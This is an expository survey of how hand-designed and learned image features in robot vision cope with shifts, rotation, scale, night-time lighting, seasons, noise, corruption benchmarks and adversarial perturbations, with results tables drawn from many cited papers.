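The gain in accuracy was surprising because blurring removes information. On a network for tiny images, even the widest blur added only about 12% to the running time. But ResNet50 still gave different labels in nearly 9% of cases. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs with a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

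They explain the remaining errors with another short signal, a single 1 among zeros, and a copy of it shifted by one place. Blurring both with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 and keeping every other value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both results add up to 8, so the blur has stopped the total from depending on position. If the next step subtracts 5 and replaces negative values with zero, as a convolutional layer can, the first result becomes all zeros and the second keeps a single 1. This nonlinear step has made the total depend on position again.

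*Frequency Pooling* (2021) later introduced a pooling step that is exactly equivariant to shifts, but a network that uses several of these steps may not be. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) also changed the nonlinear step, using polynomials, which add only a limited range of finer detail. The resulting networks are invariant to shifts of whole pixels and of fractions of a pixel. The simplest remedy is to avoid subsampling. Azulay and Weiss did this on very small images and got perfect invariance at about the same accuracy (roughly 80%), but large images would require too much computation.

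### Image pairs rotated by quarter turns

Rotation has degraded the performance of learned features much more than small shifts have. In *Who Handles Orientation?*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2026) took image pairs from MegaDepth (internet photographs of tourist attractions) and ScanNet (indoor scenes) and rotated each image by a random multiple of 90 degrees. They then compared the pose AUC at a 20-degree threshold with that for the upright pairs.

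In the table, SuperPoint and ALIKED are learned methods that find and describe keypoints, and LightGlue is a learned matcher like SuperGlue. The last three rows are Nordström and colleagues' systems, which share one design and the same seventeen training datasets.

| Method | MegaDepth, upright | MegaDepth, rotated | ScanNet, upright | ScanNet, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint with SuperGlue | 76.5 | 23.8 | 49.0 | 15.0 |
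| SuperPoint with LightGlue | 76.4 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 12.3 |
| ALIKED with LightGlue | 79.3 | 18.8 | 43.5 | 10.6 |
| Seventeen datasets, no added rotation | 83.6 | 81.2 | 68.7 | 44.3 |
| Rotation added for the matcher | 83.4 | 82.9 | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| Rotation added for descriptor and matcher | 83.2 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 68.0 |

The older methods handle differences in rotation worse than their scores suggest. Each image gets one of four rotations, so in about a quarter of the pairs both images get the same one, and those pairs remain easy. A method that scored as usual on these pairs and failed on all the others would get about a quarter of its upright score, which is 19 points for SuperPoint with SuperGlue. It scored 23.8, which implies an average of only about 6 on the pairs whose images differ in rotation.

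The system trained on seventeen datasets lost only 2.4 points under rotation on MegaDepth, although nobody had rotated its training images. To find out why, Nordström and colleagues trained the same design on MegaDepth alone. It scored 82.0 on upright pairs, about a point below a comparable system trained on all the data, but 29.1 on rotated pairs, 52 points below the other system's 81.0.

They attribute part of the robustness to aerial pictures in the larger collection, which contain natural rotation because an aerial camera can look down from any heading. If that is the main reason, the robustness came from rotation that happened to be in the data rather than from variety in general. The ScanNet results fit this reading. Without added rotation, the score there fell from 68.7 to 44.3, even though the training data included several indoor datasets. By the same rough calculation as before,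 the system averaged about 36 on indoor pairs whose images differed in rotation, around half its upright score.

### How SIFT does on rotated images

Nordström and colleagues did not test SIFT, so their results cannot show how much robustness was lost in the switch from hand-designed features. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) included SIFT in *Learning Rotation-Equivariant Features for Visual Correspondence*, which uses a different test called Roto-360. They rotated each of ten images by computer in steps of 10 degrees to make 360 pairs. Each method's score is the share of its matches that are correct to within 10 pixels.

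| Method | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| SIFT | 78.9% |
| ORB | 86.8% |
| SuperPoint | 22.9% |
| R2D2 | 15.8% |
| D2-Net | 15.6% |
| LF-Net | 75.1% |
| Lee and colleagues' equivariant network | 93.1% |

The widely cited learned features SuperPoint, R2D2 and D2-Net all did far worse than SIFT and ORB, which compute a direction for each keypoint. LF-Net, which estimates the direction with a network, nearly matched SIFT. RF-Net also uses a network to estimate direction but reached only 15.6%, so estimating a direction helps only if the estimate is consistent.

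This test strongly favours SIFT because rotation was the only change. On HPatches, a benchmark with real changes of viewpoint and lighting but no extreme rotations, Lee and colleagues found that 51.4% of SIFT's matches were correct to within 5 pixels, against 69.7% for SuperPoint and 70.7% for their own network. Early learned features had lost SIFT's built-in ability to handle large rotations, but they did better on the changes that most benchmarks measure.

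### Repairing rotation by augmentation

The most direct fix is to add rotated copies of the training images, a form of augmentation. Nordström and colleagues rotated training images by multiples of 90 degrees, which raised the rotated ScanNet score from 44.3 to about 68. The resulting systems also worked well at other angles, and their scores on upright MegaDepth pairs fell by at most 0.4 points.

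Training the descriptor on rotated images, rather than only the matcher, made little difference to accuracy. But good results then came after fewer matcher layers, so a robot could stop the matcher earlier and save time.

The effects on other upright images were mixed. WxBS is a test of 37 image pairs with extreme changes in viewpoint, lighting or sensor type. The WxBS score rose from 68.7 to 71.2 when only the matcher was trained on rotated images, but fell to 65.5 when the descriptor was too. With so few pairs, neither change is strong evidence.

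Invariance may have greater drawbacks for smaller systems. A rotation-invariant descriptor must give the same numbers for a patch at every angle, so it cannot distinguish the top left corner of a window from the bottom right one, which look alike after half a turn. An alternative is to run a descriptor that isn't invariant on several rotated copies of an image when matching, but the computing time grows with the number of copies.

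### Steerers

Bökman, Edstedt and colleagues (2023), in *Steerers*, avoid most of that extra time. Their method relies on equivariance instead of invariance. A steerer is a matrix $\rho$ that converts the descriptor of a keypoint into the descriptor it would have if the image were rotated by 90 degrees:

$$f(\text{rotated image}) = \rho\, f(\text{image}).$$

A very simple descriptor might record the strength of edges that face right, up, left and down as (5, 1, 0, 2). After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the edge that faced right faces up, and the descriptor becomes (2, 5, 1, 0). The steerer moves each number one place along, and applying it four times restores the original. SIFT without its orientation step behaves the same way, except that the steerer reorders 128 numbers. The numbers in a learned descriptor are not arranged so neatly, so training has to find the steerer matrix.

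To match two images, the program computes each image's descriptors once. It multiplies the second image's descriptors by $\rho$ zero, one, two and three times, matches each version against the first image's descriptors, and keeps the version with the most matches. For an arbitrary angle $\alpha$, the matrix becomes $\rho(\alpha) = e^{\alpha A}$, where $A$ is a single fitted matrix. Bökman and colleagues then try eight angles, 45 degrees apart.

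They tested several options with DeDoDe-B, a learned descriptor, on MegaDepth. The scores are again pose AUC at 20 degrees.

| Version of DeDoDe-B | Upright | Multiples of 90° | Multiples of 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 20 | 20 |
| Original, run on four rotated copies | 77 | 73 | 61 |
| Original, with a steerer fitted afterwards | 77 | 73 | 56 |
| Trained by augmentation to be invariant to quarter turns | 76 | 76 | 69 |
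| Trained together with a quarter-turn steerer | 79 | 79 | 68 |
| Trained with a steerer for all angles | 79 | 78 | 76 |

The invariant descriptor scored three points below the best steered ones on upright pairs. Describing and matching a pair took 63 milliseconds with the original descriptor, 254 with four rotated copies and 97 with a quarter-turn steerer. A faster way of using the steerer, which keeps the best similarity for each pair of keypoints, took 67 milliseconds.

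Surprisingly, a steerer fitted afterwards works even though the original descriptor had not learned from rotated images. Bökman and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix exists whenever the similarity of two descriptors stays the same as both images rotate together. This condition is plausible for small patches, because upright photographs already contain edges and corners at many angles. It holds less well for a larger descriptor, DeDoDe-G, whose fitted steerer raised the score on quarter turns only from 21 to 57.

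### Equivariant networks

A network's layers can also be designed to be equivariant to rotation. Such a layer applies each filter in several orientations, for example at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and keeps one feature map for each. Rotating the image by 90 degrees then rotates the maps and reorders them in a fixed way. Later layers preserve this structure, and a final step can combine the four maps into an invariant feature. The rotated copies of a filter share weights, so the network has fewer weights to learn.

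In *A case for using rotation invariant features*, Bökman and Kahl (2022) replaced the convolutional part of LoFTR with equivariant layers. LoFTR is a matcher that compares features across the whole image instead of detecting keypoints first. One equivariant version scored 81.4 on upright MegaDepth pairs, against 81.0 for ordinary LoFTR, with 4.1 million weights in the replaced part instead of 5.9 million. However, it had twice as many intermediate features, and the last pass through the training data took 2 hours 28 minutes instead of 1 hour 53 minutes. Smaller versions took hardly longer to train than LoFTR but scored one or two points lower.

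At a tolerance of 10 pixels on HPatches, LoFTR scored 96.1 on the original images, 92.6 after a 20-degree rotation and 46.2 after a 45-degree rotation. The larger equivariant version scored 97.5 on the original images and 95.9 after a 20-degree rotation. Bökman and Kahl note that the complete system is not truly invariant, because a later stage uses each feature's position in the image.

The last step, from equivariant features to an invariant descriptor, can lose much of the benefit. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of doing it on Roto-360. Averaging over the orientations gave 85.8% correct matches, taking the largest value gave 82.6%, and their own method gave 93.1%. Their method reorders the features so that the strongest orientation comes first, which keeps all the values. This is close to SIFT's orientation step, applied to learned features. When they replaced the equivariant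 layers with ordinary ones, accuracy at 5 pixels fell from 91.4% to 8.7%.

The remaining repair is training on more varied data. It needs no change to the design, but it requires a large collection of images with known geometry, and Nordström and colleagues needed about a day on eight high-end GPUs. As the ScanNet result shows, this training gives no guarantee for new kinds of scene. Equivariant layers do give a guarantee, but only for the angles built into them and only for the part of the system that uses them.

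### Robots whose cameras stay upright

Many ground robots do not need any of these repairs. A camera bolted to a delivery robot stays nearly level, and if the robot tilts on a ramp, the program can use a gravity sensor to rotate the image back. Invariance to rotation then only removes useful information. Bökman and colleagues note that people often use SIFT without its orientation step on upright images because this version distinguishes patches better. Se and colleagues' robot also used this information to reject matches with unexpected directions.

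Azulay and Weiss similarly argue that forcing a classifier to ignore regularities in its training images may reduce its accuracy if the images it is used on have the same regularities.

This argument works well for a forward-facing camera, but it does not cover every camera on a ground vehicle. *Single-Image Depth Prediction Makes Feature Matching Easier* (2020) describes a system that converts a car's camera images into views of the road from above. These views have no natural upright direction, because gravity points straight into the picture, so the system used SIFT. The public version of SuperPoint had been trained only on small rotations and was less robust.

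Drones with downward-facing cameras have the same difficulty, and in one place-recognition test rotation reduced recall to zero. Matching astronauts' photographs to satellite images is even harder. On such pairs, Nordström and colleagues' system scored 18.8 when trained on the seventeen datasets without added rotation, slightly less than SuperPoint with SuperGlue. It scored 47.7 when both the descriptor and the matcher were trained on rotated images.

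### Changes of scale

A change of scale is harder to undo than a rotation. Rotating an image by 90 degrees keeps every pixel, so the rotation can be reversed exactly. But if a robot moves to six times its original distance from a doorway that was 300 pixels tall, the doorway shrinks to 50 pixels and loses most of its detail.

Classifiers are sensitive to tiny shifts and changes of size. Azulay and Weiss found that shifting or enlarging a photograph by one pixel changed the label about 10% of the time when the photograph was close to the size the network expected. When the photograph was only about 100 pixels wide, the newer networks changed their label about 30% of the time. Zhang measured how often ResNet50's label changed between consecutive frames of short clips made from one image.

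| Change between frames | Ordinary ResNet50 | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Rotation | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Scale | 11.3% | 9.5% |

The step sizes cannot be compared in a common unit, so the table does not prove that scale is the worst of the three. It does show that the blurring Zhang added to handle shifts also helped with the other changes.

For localisation, Holliday and Dudek thought that features from a network's intermediate layers might be abstract enough to be robust to scale. Their hybrid method resizes every object-like region to the same dimensions before describing it with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This hand-designed resizing step cancels much of the change in scale before the network processes the region.

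Holliday and Dudek also measured position and rotation errors on the image pairs from a car's camera, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT alone | 0.680 | 0.149 |
| Network regions alone | 0.744 | 0.232 |
| SIFT matched within paired regions | 0.641 | 0.086 |

The network's regions alone did worse than SIFT at every distance between the two camera positions. The program used the centre of each region as its matching point, which is much less precise than a keypoint, so the regions could do worse even when the network recognised the objects. Combining the two methods worked best because the regions narrowed the search and SIFT supplied exact positions.

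Learned keypoint features usually handle changes in scale with an image pyramid, which SIFT also uses. Lee and colleagues run their network on nine copies of each image, from 1,024 down to 256 pixels in size, each smaller than the last by a factor of $2^{1/4}$. Together, the copies have about 3.3 times as many pixels as the largest one alone. For every keypoint, they keep the largest value of each descriptor entry across the copies. The pyramid raised the share of correct matches on HPatches from 68.8% to 70.7%, but made almost no difference on Roto-360, where the size never changes. Nordström and colleagues did not vary scale separately, so their results do not show whether more varied training data would handle scale as well as it handled rotation on MegaDepth.

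## Lighting, season, image noise and deliberate perturbations

When a robot maps a street in the afternoon and returns to almost the same position at night, the rotation and scale of the buildings in its images hardly change, but nearly every brightness value does. Learned features have improved most clearly on hand-designed ones under this kind of change. The first careful comparisons understated the gain, partly because their reference data were too inaccurate to show it.

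### Day and night in Aachen

The usual test is Aachen Day-Night. It provides a three-dimensional map of the old inner city of Aachen, Germany, built from daytime photographs. It also provides further photographs taken by day and by night. For each of these, a program has to compute the camera's position and orientation. The score is the share of photographs for which both errors stay within given limits, such as 0.25 metres and 2 degrees.

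In *Dense Semantic 3D Map Based Long-Term Visual Localization with Hybrid Features*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2020) ran several features on the same map. For each photograph, they used the same shortlist of stored images with every feature. Their version of SIFT was RootSIFT. The night limits were looser than the day limits.

| Feature | Day: 0.25 m / 0.5 m / 5 m | Night: 0.5 m / 1 m / 5 m |
|---|---|---|
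| SIFT | 89.7 / 95.1 / 97.7 | 41.8 / 63.3 / 81.6 |
| R2D2 | 83.0 / 91.5 / 96.5 | 43.9 / 67.3 / 86.7 |
| D2-Net | 75.6 / 86.3 / 95.0 | 40.8 / 66.3 / 85.7 |
| SIFT and R2D2 together | 89.3 / 95.4 / 97.6 | 44.9 / 67.3 / 87.8 |

SIFT was best by day and R2D2 by night, and combining them kept nearly all of both advantages. The evidence for SIFT's daytime lead is stronger. At the finest limit, SIFT led by 6.7 points, or about 55 of the 824 daytime photographs. R2D2's lead at night was only two, four and five of the 98 photographs at the three limits.

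R2D2 also had an advantage in training. *R2D2* (2019) lists daytime pictures from Aachen among its training images, along with copies that a style-transfer program had turned into artificial night scenes. Shi and colleagues used a version trained on all of these images, so its night result is partly in-domain. Its daytime loss to SIFT is more striking because it had trained on daytime Aachen pictures too.

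The reference poses caused a bigger problem, because people had marked 10 to 30 points by hand in each night photograph, and such marks can easily be 5 to 10 pixels off. Zhang, Sattler and Scaramuzza (2020), in *Reference Pose Generation for Long-term Visual Localization*, rendered the 3D model from each estimated camera position, matched the result to the photograph with learned features, and corrected the position step by step. Existing methods were up to 47% more accurate when measured against the corrected poses. *SFD2* (2023) reports that R2D2 placed 76.5% of the night photographs within 0.25 metres, although Shi and colleagues had measured only 43.9% within 0.5 metres. The two systems differ in other ways, but much of the jump presumably comes from better reference poses. Active Search, a localisation method based on SIFT, reached 39.8%, so the gap between learned features and SIFT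 at night had been large all along.

The daytime poses may favour SIFT a little. They come from structure-from-motion, which computes all camera positions and 3D points together from matched keypoints, usually SIFT keypoints. Zhang and colleagues point out that a benchmark built this way measures how well a method reproduces the reference procedure's answer.

### The best current figures

Zhang and colleagues also extended the test to 191 night photographs, in a version called Aachen v1.1. *Residual Learning for Image Point Descriptors* (2023) gives results on it for SIFT with and without a learned addition to the descriptor. *ImLoc* (2026) describes a system that stores ordinary photographs with a depth value for each pixel and matches them with RoMa. Its comparison includes SuperPoint with SuperGlue. The table adds results for LoFTR, measured in *WovenAnchor Matcher* (2026), and for DKM,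 a matcher that pairs up every pixel, quoted in *Improving Local Feature Matching by Entropy-inspired Scale Adaptability and Flow-endowed Local Consistency* (2026).

| Method | Day, 0.25 m | Night, 0.25 m | Night, 0.5 m | Night, 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 82.3 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 72.8 |
| SIFT with a learned addition | 87.0 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 95.3 |
| SuperPoint with SuperGlue | 88.1 | 73.3 | 87.4 | 97.9 |
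| ImLoc | 89.3 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 99.0 |
| LoFTR | 88.7 | 76.4 | 91.1 | 97.9 |
| DKM | 89.7 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 99.5 |

These systems differ in more than their features, and at the strictest night limit DKM places only one more photograph than LoFTR. The 2026 paper that quotes DKM calls the benchmark "already highly saturated", and the new matcher in *WovenAnchor Matcher* does not beat LoFTR, which dates from 2021. By day there has been almost no progress. DKM places 89.7% of the photographs within 0.25 metres, the same share that Shi and colleagues measured for SIFT in 2020. At night the share within 0.25 metres is about 30 percentage points higher for the best learned systems than for SIFT.

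Matching in the dark remains difficult, despite nearly full scores on Aachen. Kim and Kim (2026), in *MatcherCompass*, tested nine matching systems, including SIFT, ORB, LoFTR and DKM, on pictures that a vehicle's cameras took in a valley at about 11 in the morning and 11 at night. With images 512 pixels wide, no system scored a pose AUC above 10 at a 10-degree limit. The task was harder than Aachen's in that each system had only one daytime picture to match against, whereas Aachen systems typically combine matches from ten to fifty. The camera had also moved only a short way between the pictures, which makes the direction of movement hard to estimate. But at the same places, SuperPoint with SuperGlue scored 23.9 when both pictures came from a thermal camera, so a good part of the failure must be due to the use of visible light.

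### Why gradients fail after dark

Night in a city reverses the contrast around lit windows. It also brings uneven light, which SIFT's normalisation cannot cancel. A street lamp may light half of a patch and leave the other half black, so some gradients disappear and others appear at the edge of the lamplight.

Zhou, Sattler and Jacobs (2016), in *Evaluating Local Features for Day-Night Matching*, measured how the change from day to night affects feature matching, using 1,722 images from 17 fixed webcams so that the viewpoint stayed the same. Most detectors found fewer keypoints at night, and often not the same ones as in the daytime. SIFT's own detector gave the most precise matches, but only 20 to 40 correct ones for each pair of day and night images. Most of these came from small patches, probably because light is more likely to be even across a small area.

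For a descriptor like SIFT's, a small patch therefore avoids the uneven light but contains little that distinguishes it from other patches, while a large patch contains more detail but also includes the lamp's effects. Hand-designed methods can address parts of this problem. *DCI* (2019), for instance, estimates whether light and dark have changed places in a patch and reorders the descriptor to compensate. A trained network can instead learn which parts of a large patch to rely on. Every gradient around a window may change between noon and midnight, but the arrangement of windows, cornice and roofline stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute R2D2's advantage to this, and add that learned descriptors can also use colour.

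Researchers have disagreed about whether the detector or the descriptor is more responsible. *D2 Net* (2019) points to detectors, which look for corners and blobs in low-level image detail and don't find the same ones again after dark. Zhou and colleagues tested TILDE, a detector trained for changes of lighting. It found about half of the daytime keypoints again at night, far more than the other detectors, but its matches were among the least precise because the RootSIFT descriptor could not describe those points well enough.

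Two later experiments allow a rough division. Pautrat, Larsson and colleagues (2020), in *Online Invariance Selection for Local Feature Descriptors*, kept SIFT's keypoints and replaced only the descriptor. On Aachen's 98 night photographs, the share located within the tightest limit rose from 54.1% with an upright RootSIFT to 72.4%, although their training images, like R2D2's, included artificial Aachen nights. Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Optimizing Attention-Based Sparse Matching for Diverse Local Features*, did the reverse, keeping a learned descriptor and matcher and changing the keypoints:

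| Keypoints, with ALIKED descriptors and LightGlue | Day, 0.25 m | Night, 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (learned) | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| SuperPoint (learned) | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| ORB (hand-designed) | 82.9 | 71.4 |

ORB's keypoints cost 7 points by day and 17 by night, so the detector does matter more in the dark. But 71.4% is still far above the 39.8% that *SFD2* gives for Active Search, in which both keypoints and descriptors are SIFT's. Learning the description and the matching recovers a large share of the night photographs even when fixed rules choose the points. (Wang's figures are for the original 98 night photographs and are not comparable with those for the larger set.)

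### What the extra tolerance costs

SIFT's daytime lead has two likely causes. Shi and colleagues attribute it to SIFT placing its keypoints more exactly than networks that detect and describe in one step. Pautrat and colleagues argue that every added invariance makes a descriptor less distinctive, which suggests a second cause. They trained one network to produce four descriptors, with and without invariance to lighting and to rotation. On pairs of images with the same lighting, the two descriptors without lighting invariance matched better. Their full system computes all four distances and weights them by how well the surrounding regions agree, so the sunlit half of an image can use a different mixture from the shaded half.

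Tolerance also produces false matches. When Zhang and colleagues built 3D models of Aachen, SIFT reconstructed the city correctly. D2-Net, which copes better with night and winter, matched some unrelated buildings, so its model wrongly joined separate parts of the city. For a robot that builds its own map, false matches can be worse than too few matches.

The gain at night can disappear if the camera also rotates. Pautrat and colleagues took Zhou's webcam images, digitally rotated half of the pairs, and matched each image to one taken around noon. R2D2 had slightly lower precision than RootSIFT (17.5% against 18.8%), although it had higher recall, finding 16.2% of the possible matches against 11.2%. HardNet, a learned descriptor designed for patches that a SIFT-style step has already rotated to a standard orientation, reached 23.2% precision and 19.4% recall. The four-descriptor system did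 best, with 29.1% precision and 31.7% recall.

### Seasons on the road

Seasons change the scene as well as the light. Single-image features from AlexNet had already recognised many places between summer and winter on the Nordland railway, but a vehicle also needs its exact position. *Why Not Replace?* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two systems for finding that position on drives through the same streets in spring, autumn and winter. One used only ORB keypoints. The other used ORB to follow the car's movement from frame to frame and used learned keypoints to match selected frames to a stored map.

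The learned keypoints reduced the average error by 47%. On a cloudy winter morning, the position was off by 13.5 metres with ORB alone and 5.6 metres with SuperPoint added. On a spring evening, the error fell from 10.5 metres to between 3.2 and 5.4, depending on the learned keypoint. On one sunny winter afternoon, ORB alone was slightly better than any combination, with an error of 2.3 metres. Estimates of movement over short stretches often became slightly less accurate, because the position estimate jumps whenever the map corrects it.

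### Noise, blur and compression

Night images are also noisy, and a long exposure on a moving robot blurs them. People often say that convolutional networks are less robust to noise and blur than older features were, and some evidence supports this for blur.

SIFT beat AlexNet's features on blur in the matching tests by Fischer and colleagues, and on an older set of 48 real photographs it also beat them on JPEG compression. A related paper, *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), explains SIFT's advantage. SIFT detects both sharp and soft edges from the differences between neighbouring pixels, then normalises these differences so that the strength of the edge matters less. AlexNet had learned from mostly sharp photographs. Training another network on blurred patches removed most of the weakness but, as with rotation, someone has to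 anticipate the change.

*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) traced how degraded images affected the layers of several image classifiers. Blur changed the first layer's output only slightly but the last convolutional layer's output a lot. Noise visibly changed the output from the first layer on. JPEG compression reduced accuracy only when the quality setting dropped below 10.

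Hardly any studies directly compare hand-designed features with convolutional networks on noisy images, but noise does degrade some hand-designed features. *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise* (2016) trained linear classifiers on two of them, HOG and LBP, and found that accuracy fell steadily as noise increased. In *Fourier descriptors based on the structure of the human primary visual cortex* (2015), noise on pictures of household objects clearly affected SIFT and strongly affected HOG, but hardly affected several descriptors of the whole image. Neither study tested a convolutional network on the same noisy images. Lowe found that SIFT detects about 90% of its keypoints again after 10% noise, but detecting keypoints again is a different task, so this result doesn't provide the missing comparison.

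### ImageNet-C and the comparison with people

The claim about noise comes mostly from comparisons between networks and people. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested both on degraded images, and the networks' accuracy fell faster than people's as the degradation increased. Training a network on one kind of noise made it better than people at that kind but barely helped with another, even when the two looked alike to people.

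Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich turned such tests into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, artificial snow and fog, and JPEG compression. A network must not train on any of them. If $E_{s,c}(f)$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

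$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})},$$

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, scored 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich then subtracted each network's error on clean images to measure how much error the corruption added. By that measure ResNet-50 was no better than AlexNet, so it made fewer mistakes on corrupted photographs only because it was more accurate overall.

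Models have improved greatly since then. In 2025, Oriane Siméoni and colleagues reported an mCE of about 20 for DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, with only a simple classifier trained on top of its features. Its training included blurred and recoloured images, so some of the test corruptions resembled its training data. The corruptions are also synthetic, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to such changes is a poor guide to robustness to natural ones.

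The ImageNet-C results cannot show whether the switch from hand-designed features to convolutional networks reduced robustness, because Hendrycks and Dietterich tested no system based on SIFT or HOG. Their baseline, AlexNet, is itself a convolutional network. They showed that networks were fragile compared with people, but a SIFT classifier might have been even more fragile.

### Texture and shape

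One explanation for this fragility was that networks recognise objects by texture rather than shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that had the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

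They then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these chose the shape 81% of the time. Training on repainted and ordinary photographs together lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, but the network trained on repainted photographs alone had an mCE of 77.3, despite its strong preference for shape. The gain in robustness therefore probably came more from the variety of the training images than from the preference for shape.

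Later work has weakened the original finding. Larger models have moved closer to human behaviour. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape in 87% of cases. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the test itself, because it forces a choice between two clues and does not measure how much a network relies on either. They removed shape, texture or colour from pictures one at a time and measured how much performance fell. On this measure, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet relied mainly on local shape, such as short pieces of outline, and networks with newer designs or training methods relied on it less.

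SIFT and HOG describe something close to local shape, and a bag of visual words ignores how those features are arranged. Robot perception methods therefore already relied more on local detail than on overall form before the switch to networks.

### Deliberate perturbations

Unlike noise or fog, an adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes to make a system fail. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for people to see could make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Other networks, including some trained on different images, often mislabelled the same altered photograph.

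Such changes are easy to find because every step from pixels to output is differentiable. The backpropagation used in training can also compute how the loss $J$ depends on each input value $x_i$. For a small change $\delta$,

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}.$$

If no input value $x_i$ may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the loss $J$ can rise by as much as $\varepsilon \sum_i |\partial J/\partial x_i|$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose all the derivatives are equally large. With random noise, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388, times the effect of a single change. If every change raises the loss, the total is 150,528 times that effect. A network can therefore withstand ordinary noise and still fail under a much weaker perturbation calculated to raise the loss.

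Altered objects are a greater worry for robots than altered camera data, which an attacker can rarely access. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier read it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, so the attack was easier than it would be against a whole vehicle. A real car has to find the sign first, and may also have a map showing a stop sign at that junction.

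Training a network on deliberately perturbed images, known as adversarial training, reduces the errors that such perturbations cause but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It protects best against the kinds of perturbation used in training.

SIFT has no such convenient derivative, because the choice of a peak among 26 neighbours, or of the highest bin in a histogram, jumps from one result to another. But its rules are public, so an attacker can target the places where it jumps. Thanh-Toan Do, Ewa Kijak, Teddy Furon and Laurent Amsaleg studied such attacks in 2010, before AlexNet, on systems that search large collections for copies of an image. Someone who wants to distribute a pirated picture has a reason to make such a search fail.

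They first tried an earlier attack, which removes keypoints by small local changes, but it did not defeat a real search system. Then they attacked the direction that SIFT assigns to each keypoint. If a small change in the patch changes this direction, SIFT describes the patch at a new angle, and all 128 numbers in the description can change. In tests with a database of 100,000 images, this stopped altered pictures from matching their originals.

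The attack on SIFT hid an image from a search, whereas the stickers made a classifier give a particular wrong answer. Nobody applied both attacks to the same task with the same limit on visible change, so the results cannot show whether SIFT or learned features are easier to deceive. The attack on SIFT does show that deliberate deception was possible without neural networks. Networks reduced the effort, because a general calculation now does what Do and colleagues had to work out from the details of SIFT.

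## New objects, cameras and backgrounds in recognition and manipulation

A household robot rarely sees a mug as a photographer would frame it, even in good light and with nobody trying to deceive the robot. The mug may be small in the image or half hidden, and the kitchen behind it appears in no training picture. Early results suggested that convolutional features would handle such changes far better than hand-designed ones.

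### Product photographs and webcams

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) compared SURF with DeCAF features, the late activations of a network built like AlexNet and trained on ImageNet. They used the Office dataset, which has pictures of everyday objects from three sources: Amazon product photographs, and a digital SLR camera and a webcam used in an office. For each kind of feature, they trained a simple classifier on one source and tested it on webcam pictures.

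| Training pictures | SURF | DeCAF (fc6) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 11.1% | 52.2% |
| SLR camera | 38.8% | 91.5% |
| A few webcam pictures | 51.1% | 78.3% |
| Amazon and a few webcam pictures | 23.2% | 80.7% |

Adding the Amazon product photographs to the webcam training pictures cut accuracy by more than half with SURF but raised it slightly with DeCAF. Donahue and colleagues concluded that DeCAF had largely removed the shift from SLR camera to webcam. Training on a few webcam pictures still worked better than training on all the product photographs, so the shift from Amazon to webcam remained.

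The network had also learned from over a million labelled photographs, while SURF had not been trained on any. That training seems to have been decisive, because in a separate object recognition test the same network with random weights did only about as well as traditional hand-designed features.

### Cars and cows

Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, ran a much broader test with twelve image collections. Their hand-designed baseline was a bag of 1,000 visual words, built from SIFT descriptors on a dense grid. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to find cars in one collection and tested it on that collection and three others, then did the same for cows. They measured average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

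To measure how much a classifier depends on its own collection, they defined

$$CD = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S - O)/100}},$$

where $S$ is the score on the training collection's own test pictures and $O$ is the average score on the other collections. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The gap $S - O$ cannot exceed 100 points, so $CD$ cannot exceed about 0.73.

The table gives the results for classifiers trained on ETH80, a collection of pictures taken in a laboratory, in which the cars are toys.

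| Trained on ETH80 | Cars, SIFT words | Cars, DeCAF | Cows, SIFT words | Cows, DeCAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ETH80 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 29.8 | 91.9 |
| Average on three other collections | 16.4 | 46.5 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Relative drop | 83% | 54% | 93% | 94% |
| $CD$ | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

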